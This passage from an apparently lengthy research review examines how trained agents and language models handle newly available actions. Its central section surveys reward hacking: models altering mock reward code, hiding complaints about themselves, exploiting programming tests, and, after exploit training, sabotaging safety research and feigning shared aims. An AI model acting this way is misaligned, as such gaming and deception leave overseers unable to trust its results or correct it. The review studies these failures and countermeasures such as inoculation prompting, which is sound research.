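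None of these studies rewarded otherwise identical models for using different tools and then compared how they treated a new one. Gao and colleagues' result comes closest, because the model trained on fixed sequences used the tools most similar to its training tools more often. But the comparison covers two trained models and omits the model before training, so some of the preference may have been there already. Similar tools may also have been easier to use. In Blankenstein and colleagues' study, several models from different companies favoured the same tools. Shared wording or shared web text could explain this even if the companies rewarded tool use differently.

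Developers can reduce these preferences without knowing their cause. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the tools that could handle a request, then picked one of them at random. The list almost never included an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. A suitable new tool on the list is immediately as likely to be picked as the others, but it is picked no more often than them even if it turns out to be much better.

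## Do models that learned to exploit a reward use new exploits when these become possible?

Suppose the can-collecting robot earns its points from a sensor that counts cans dropped into a bin. It could score well by repeatedly taking one can out and dropping it back in. An agent exploits its reward when it scores well in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking* or specification gaming.

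Now suppose the designers fix the sensor but later connect the robot to the computer that stores its count, which makes editing the count a new exploit. If the robot's network has one output per action, its practice at the bin does little to determine the new action's score. A language model scores actions through text, and its earlier training may have linked the two tricks as ways of getting points without doing the work. Rewarding the old trick could then make the new one more likely.

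Habits of reasoning could also carry over to new exploits. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, older systems mostly found exploits by accident, whereas recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and exploit the evaluation on purpose.

### Exploits offered as multiple-choice answers

Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*. They wrote eight sets of questions in which a bad answer scored better than an honest one. The four training sets involved mild faults, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The four test sets involved more serious ones, including a case where an email assistant could hide a complaint about itself. The exploit was always one of the listed answers, so the test measured whether the model would choose an exploit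 but not whether it could find one.

In each of 15 training rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote five answers to every question and then trained on the highest-scoring one. Afterwards it chose the exploit on the test sets 2.6 times as often as before, on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on the email task to 19 points on a task about choosing between two programs. The model also reasoned more often about how its answer would be judged, and the researchers think this reasoning may be what carried over.

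This result compares the model only with itself before training. A second, better-controlled experiment trained some models on answers that exploited the reward and others on helpful and honest answers, and gave the rest no further training. Models trained on the exploiting answers exploited the reward on unseen sets 1.3 to 2 times as often as the better control. But training on honest answers also raised the rate in most settings, perhaps because any further training weakens a model's safeguards or teaches it the question format. Part of the 2.6-fold increase may have the same cause.

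At least half of the training questions were exploitable, a far larger share than in ordinary training. The exploits were also so easy that a model might pick one by accident.

### A curriculum that ended with the reward itself

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, arranged exploitable tasks from mild to serious. A model could first score well by agreeing with the user's opinions, then by praising bad poems, then by claiming that an unfinished checklist was complete. The last task, which never appeared in training, gave the model access to a mock version of the code that computed its reward, and some models altered the code. Training the models not to exploit the early tasks reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) described the series in *Honesty to Subterfuge* and repeated it with small changes.

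The repeat used GPT-4o mini. Before training, the model never exploited the checklist tasks or altered the reward code in 10,240 attempts at each. After training with the standard method, it still never altered the code. This is weak evidence against transfer, because two of the three runs stopped after the second task, when the model had produced fewer than ten successful exploits to learn from. Each test also had only 1,024 attempts, so the true rate could be up to about 0.3%.

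In another version, the model could make up to five attempts while it generated training examples, seeing its score and reflecting after each failure. Models from two of the three runs then altered the reward code in single attempts at test time, though very rarely.

On the harder checklist task, reflection without any training raised the share of series that ended in an exploit from almost zero to as much as 97%, depending on the model. A model can therefore find a new exploit by trying things within a conversation, much as Sinii and colleagues' agent learned what its actions did. But neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini altered the reward code through reflection alone, so the few cases of this after the curriculum are some evidence that practice on the earlier tasks carried over.

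McKee-Reid and colleagues note that their tasks are artificial, because exploiting them was the only way to earn a high reward and every training example was an exploit. Denison and colleagues had also tried a version closer to ordinary training in both respects, with similar results. But the rerun was small, with as few as ten training examples in a stage.

### New exploits in programming tasks

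EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* comes closest to a direct test of the question. The researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types, and tested them on the other 13:

| Model | New exploits found when asked to look | New exploits used without being asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | about 35% | about 25% |
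| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | about 35% | under 5% |

The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS often used them without being asked. A test of ability alone would not have shown this difference.

Before fine-tuning, the models could already find, if told to look, most of the exploits they later used. The training therefore mainly changed how readily they used what they knew. This limits what the experiment shows about whether models discover new exploits, though a few exploits did appear only after fine-tuning. It matters less for whether models use exploits that become possible, since a developer who adds a new tool or file also wants to know whether the model will apply old knowledge to it.

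These models learned from examples. When EleutherAI trained smaller Qwen models with reinforcement learning, the models learned to exploit very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

Reinforcement learning did produce transfer in *Countdown-Code* (2026), which trained models on number puzzles that they could exploit and tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems where the exploits work differently. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters went from a 3% exploit rate before training to 38% afterwards. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model given the same training was still at 3% after learning from examples and reached 17% after reinforcement learning.

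Anthropic studied a model that learned to get high scores from a flawed *reward model*, a network that scores answers in place of a person. The training rewarded the model for exploiting 46 of 51 known biases and excluded all data where the other five could apply. The model generalized better when trained on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers than on high-scoring answers alone. It had already trained on documents about the biases, so it may have learned about the held-out ones there.

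Exploits can also be loopholes in rules. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on realistic regulations, then tested them on two sets of rules with planted loopholes. The best of several saved versions found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes than models trained directly on those sets, which found about 52%. Choosing the best version inflates this result. Direct training was also a weak baseline on one set, where sampling many answers and keeping the best found 61%, but the best transferred version still beat both methods. The score counts loopholes found, so it reflects ability more than any preference for loopholes over honest work.

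*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks. R1-Zero, which was trained more heavily with reinforcement learning, exploited the tasks substantially more often. Reinforcement learning also changes many other things about a model, including how long it reasons, so the comparison does not show that practice with particular exploits caused the difference.

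### From exploits to other misconduct

A model that learns to exploit a reward may carry over more than a tendency to seek high scores. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) trained models on low-stakes exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that these models later used new exploits and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated situations. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehavior *emergent misalignment*.

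MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that models that learned to exploit the company's own programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. The models had never taken these actions during the programming tasks, which gave them no chance to do so.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at the UK's AI Security Institute to reproduce this with four openly available models. In one setting, the prompt described three exploits and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them. Misconduct increased much less consistently, and averaged 4% to 6% over six tests in the runs where it was most striking.

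In the other setting, the models had read some 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits, and the prompt did not mention them. Both Olmo models learned to exploit, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The need for hints therefore varies by model, and even the Olmo models had learned of the exploits from the documents. The Olmo models' average misconduct rate was between 6% and 13%, mostly because of one test in which the model could frame a colleague for wrongdoing, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%.

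Golechha and colleagues also trained control models the same way, but with the exploits closed off. The control for their most misaligned model also drifted slightly towards misconduct, so without it they would have overestimated the effect for that model. In a third setting that combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model behaved better after learning to exploit than its comparison models.

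### Changing how training presents the exploit

*Inoculation prompting* tells a model in its training prompt that exploiting the test is fine. Exploiting the test then counts as compliance rather than disobedience, so training is less likely to change how the model acts elsewhere. This was the most reliable of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested. The models still exploited the tasks, but they did not go on to wider misconduct.

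Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested the method on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Their 103 programming problems had deliberately wrong tests, and the prompt contained hints about the exploits. They also tried giving the model the reassurance in advance, through about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting exploitation as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The table compares the models after reinforcement learning:

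| Training | Exploits the tests | Misconduct score |
|---|---|---|
| No reassurance | nearly always | 0.25–0.36 |
| Reassurance in the training prompt | nearly always | about the same as models that never exploited |
| Reassurance in documents beforehand | nearly always | 0.37–0.55 |

The ranges cover five runs without reassurance and four with documents, and they do not overlap. Only one of the 126 ways of dividing nine runs into groups of five and four separates them this completely, so if the documents made no difference, the chance of this result would be about 0.008.

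The documents seemed to have worked before training began. The model's outputs included favourable statements about exploiting tests, arguments for this view in debate and approving comments on its own exploits. But after training it was worse than a model that had never been given the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that ordinary training text already links exploiting a reward with wider misconduct, and that their documents strengthened this link instead of breaking it.

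Another experiment tested whether documents could create a new link, using text that associated exploiting rewards with consequentialism, the view that outcomes decide whether an act is right. After learning to exploit, models that had read these documents gave far more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. The same reinforcement learning barely changed the answers of models that had not read them. How learning an exploit changes a model's other behavior therefore seems to depend partly on what the text it read earlier associated with exploiting, much as an embedding determines which new tools a policy treats like old ones. This evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks.

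Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts, and the highest misconduct on two of their tests came from models trained with them. The researchers later agreed with a reader that the low misconduct rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. They also came to suspect that misconduct had stayed low because the experiment penalized the model for drifting from its starting point.

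There is better evidence that inoculation limits wider misconduct than that it stops new exploits. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that inoculation only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and reports that Anthropic used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites an argument that any fixed training prompt would produce some of the effect, because the model learns to show the trained behavior only when it sees the prompt.

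Models can retain misconduct that appears only under some prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models to write insecure code under a prompt that called them malicious and evil. Without a prompt, or with one asking for helpful and honest behaviour, the models showed no misconduct beyond insecure code. Telling them that they were evil easily elicited wider misconduct, and telling them that they wrote secure code also elicited it to some degree.

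## Can the treatment of a new action be predicted from training?

An engineer who is about to lift a mask or connect a new tool may want to know three things: what score the policy will give the new action, what return the agent will get once the action is available and, if there are several new actions, which one the agent will choose. An accurate answer to one can leave the others unanswered. Suppose the can-collecting robot gains two chargers, which its network will score at 3.0 and 3.1. A forecast of 3.05 for both is off by 0.05, but it doesn't show which charger the robot will use if it always takes the highest-scoring action. If both chargers work equally well, even a perfect forecast of the return doesn't show which one it will use.

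### Reading the score before lifting the mask

In familiar states, an engineer can measure how the policy will treat a masked action instead of predicting it. Running the trained network on recorded states without the mask gives the probabilities that the policy will use in those states, as long as the weights stay frozen. The same works for an action-in network if the engineer gives it the new action's description.

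Once the agent takes a newly unlocked action, it may reach states that the mask had always kept it out of, which the training record doesn't contain. If the policy gives the action a probability of 0.02 at every step, the agent takes it at least once in 100 steps with probability $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$. A simulator can supply the missing states, but without one the engineer can't run the network on them.

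When an actor chooses the action and a critic only estimates values, the critic's estimates can wrongly predict how the policy will treat a new action. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a problem with one state and actions between −5 and 5. Rewards peaked at −2 and 2, but the agent's fixed data contained only actions between −3 and 0, and the critic overvalued actions outside that range. With a small bonus for varied choices (a weight of 0.1), the actor rarely sampled those actions and settled correctly near −2, although the critic's highest value was elsewhere. With a weight of 0.15, the actor sampled the whole range at first, the critic's errors grew, and the policy drifted towards the overvalued actions.

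Predicting a score from the training history, without running the finished network, is harder. The suppression theorem of Zabounidis and colleagues gives a bound on an action's probability in an unvisited state, but calculating the bound requires the network's features for that state. Computing the score directly from those features is simpler and gives an exact value. The theorem is more useful for explaining why rarely valid actions lose probability than for predicting how much they lose.

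### Hiding some actions during training

An engineer can also hide some of the existing actions, train on the rest and then make the hidden ones available, as Jain and colleagues did. If the hidden actions are a random sample of the kind that will be added later, the agent's return with them is a fair forecast of its return with future actions. The forecast will be slightly too high if the engineer uses the hidden actions to choose the best version of the policy.

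A small test can miss rare failures. If an engineer holds out 20 actions and the policy misuses none of them, it could still misuse up to about 14% of such actions, because at that rate a sample of 20 would contain no failures about 5% of the time. The test also doesn't show how the policy will treat actions from a different source, such as a shop's first products in a new category.

An average return also doesn't show which actions go wrong. In Jain and colleagues' stacking task, the policy sometimes failed because it started a tower with a tall but unstable shape, such as a pyramid. In the ball puzzles, it sometimes got the direction of an unseen conveyor belt wrong. An engineer could look for such mistakes by recording the policy's choice in each test, and would then be forecasting its choices instead of its return.

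After the test, many engineers will want to retrain on all the actions, including the hidden ones. The retrained policy is a different network from the one they tested, so the forecast holds only if separate training runs produce similar policies.

### Measuring distance from familiar actions

Jain and colleagues also found that success fell gradually as new tools became less like the training tools, so a new action's distance from the training actions gives some indication of return. The span condition is a stricter version of this idea for linear problems.

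The distance between a new action's description and those seen in training is a weaker guide to whether the policy will choose it. Suppose every kettle in training was red and large, and these kettles sold well. A new red travel kettle and a new large blue one may be equally far from the old ones. Which one the network prefers depends on whether it learned to rely on colour or size. The training data fit both, and distance doesn't show which the network learned.

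### When training leaves the answer open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details, such as the random starting weights, then determine which model it returns. One of the paper's examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so the early data determine only this difference.

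For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the epidemic in the first case, and less than 5% in the second. A fitting algorithm will return one pair or the other depending on where it starts.

The same happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ImageNet, the standard test, all of them were about 76% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, average accuracy fell to 26%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But any two networks disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 16% on ImageNet. Part of this increase comes from the extra mistakes, since two networks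 can be wrong in different ways. One network's overall accuracy was a good predictor of another's, but its answers on individual images were not.

In other tests the overall score varied too. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images only weakly predicted its accuracy on altered ones.

A masked action in a network with one output per action is an extreme case, because its weights never change from their random starting values. In the earlier example with large starting weights, a masked action had about a 19% chance of outscoring the best trained action, so about nine or ten of 50 such networks would prefer it in that state. The design is enough to predict that share, but finding out which networks prefer the masked action requires checking each one.

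### Policies that match in training

Researchers call this variation among equally good models *multiplicity*. According to the review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), most attention has gone to conflicting predictions and explanations. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) studied multiplicity in policies. They trained 100 networks to copy the same expert driving a simulated taxi, which has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They used software to work out every state each policy could reach, rather than sampling test runs. Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

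The researchers then asked five of these matching policies to complete more jobs. The table shows the probability that each one finished them all:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

Tests on five jobs could not have predicted these differences, because the policies were indistinguishable in those tests. But an engineer who had trained all five policies could have compared their choices in the new states beforehand and seen that they disagreed. The same comparison would work for a new action. Disagreement is a warning that training did not determine how the policies treat the action, while agreement is weaker evidence that it did, since all the policies may share the same mistake.

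Gross and colleagues also built a set of permitted actions for each state, containing every action that at least one of the five agents would choose. It was always possible to finish using only permitted actions, even with ten jobs. For a new action, such a set would be a cautious forecast of what an agent trained in the same way might do.

The taxi policies learned by imitation, but agents that learn from reward also vary between training runs. Hussing and colleagues trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds per task. The returns were high, but the action probabilities differed greatly. On a task that rewards running, one agent started with a small hop, another walked first, and a third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

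To make the softmax less sensitive where value estimates are unreliable, they first divide each action value by a *temperature*. They prove that if the temperature is at least the largest difference between two runs' action values in a state, divided by a constant $\kappa$, the two policies differ by a KL divergence of at most $2\kappa$.

Suppose two runs both value a familiar action at 3, but one values a new action at 1 and the other at 5. At a temperature of 1, the first policy takes the new action 12% of the time and the second 88%. The disagreement is 4, so with $\kappa = 0.5$ the temperature rises to 8, and the probabilities become 44% and 56%. Both policies are now much easier to predict, but only because they choose almost at random.

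An engineer may have only one run. Hussing and colleagues therefore train two critics in each run and use the disagreement between them as a substitute for disagreement between runs, after finding evidence that the two are related. Their method cut the differences between policies by about a factor of 100, with little or no loss of return at suitable settings. However, it measures disagreement only on actions that the current policy samples, because the critics' estimates for unseen actions can be very wrong.

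### How much of the variation is noise?

Policies can also seem to differ because the test itself is noisy. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that when the same trained robot-arm policy was tested twice, its success counts differed by an average of 2 out of 10. Chance alone would produce an average difference of about 1.8 between two batches of ten independent tries with a 50% success rate. For one type of policy, four training seeds differed no more than chance would explain. For another, SmolVLA, the seeds did differ, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all.

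Language models trained by reinforcement learning also vary between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports the effect on behaviour of two reward objectives, each used in three training runs. With one objective, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its direction depended on the seed. With the other, it was +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the objectives, so a forecast based on one run of each could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

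### A parallel with new states

Separate training runs sometimes produce the same behaviour even though the training reward did not call for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end, and this pattern was consistent across seeds. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than the reward it trained on.

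A forecast of return can miss whether an agent is seeking a goal or reaching it by accident. In another test, described in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the relocated coin in 59% of levels. This is weak evidence that it was looking for the coin, because a baseline agent collected it in 55.5% of levels, and an agent running through a level often hits the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

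It is hard to predict how a change in training will affect what agents do in the test. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that agents kept heading for the top right corner even after training in which the cheese was only near it.

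Another maze experiment resembles the choice between the red and blue kettles. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data fit "go to the yellow object" and "go to the line" equally well, so the researchers could discover the network's strong bias towards colour over shape only by testing.

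Langosco and colleagues found further evidence that a critic's estimates can be a poor guide to what the agent will do. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood at the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it every time it got there, in 114 trials, although the critic rated the states beyond the wall lower.

The comparison between CoinRun and new actions is closest for action-in networks. Their trained weights process both unfamiliar action descriptions and unfamiliar states, so separate runs may well share the same biases. The comparison fails for a masked action with its own output. The CoinRun agent had used every action in training, and only the situation was new. The weights for a permanently masked action reflect no experience, so nothing should make policies trained from different seeds treat it alike.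 A new action also takes probability away from the old ones, whereas moving the coin doesn't change the set of actions.

### Forecasting rare choices by language models

A language model's new tool may cause problems in only a tiny share of requests, too few to show up in an ordinary test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate such rates from the probability that the model will produce the behaviour on each test request. Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. The researchers found that the logarithm of these highest probabilities follows a power law as the number of requests grows, so a test with 1,000 requests can support a forecast for 100,000.

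For example, suppose the most dangerous 1% of requests start at a probability of $e^{-8}$, or about 1 in 3,000, and the most dangerous 0.1% start at $e^{-6}$, or about 1 in 400. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by another quarter each time the fraction of requests is divided by ten, the most dangerous 0.001% start at $e^{-3.4}$, or about 1 in 30. A deployment with 100,000 requests would probably include one like that, although no request in the test came close.

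The paper acknowledges that forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test requests, and that deployment outcomes depend partly on chance. To apply the method to a new tool, a developer would have to include the tool's description in the test requests. The forecast would then be based on the trained model's response to the tool, like reading the score of a masked action, and not on the model's training.

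### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would make the forecasts before anyone unlocks the action:

1. Choose several actions to mask throughout training. Some should be useful and some useless, and some should resemble familiar actions while others do not.
2. Train many copies of each network design with different seeds, including networks with one output per action and networks that read descriptions.
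3. Record forecasts of each new action's probability, the agent's return and its choice among the new actions. Make one set from the training record alone, another from the results of hiding other actions, a third from the other seeds and a fourth by reading the scores in recorded states.
4. Freeze the weights, unlock the actions and test each policy several times, so that noise in the test does not look like a difference between seeds.
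5. Compare the forecasts with the results, and with simple guesses such as equal probabilities for all actions.

Training more seeds gives a much more precise estimate of how often a design produces networks that prefer the new action. If 4 of 20 networks prefer it, the true share for that design could be from about 6% to 44%. With 20 of 100, the range narrows to between 13% and 29%. Training 100 seeds would take a lot of compute for large agents, but the taxi experiment shows that it is feasible for small ones.

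Zabounidis and colleagues carried out several of these steps, with four seeds for each kind of network. But they do not report forecasts made before removing the masks, or make clear how the agents chose actions afterwards. Their masks also allowed each of the rare actions in some states, so the agents could learn about those actions. Jain and colleagues hid actions completely, froze the policy and compared several designs over five or more seeds. They measured the return with the hidden actions but did not forecast which of them the policy would choose. Gross and colleagues used the most seeds and kept an exact record of behaviour, but the taxi had the same six actions throughout.
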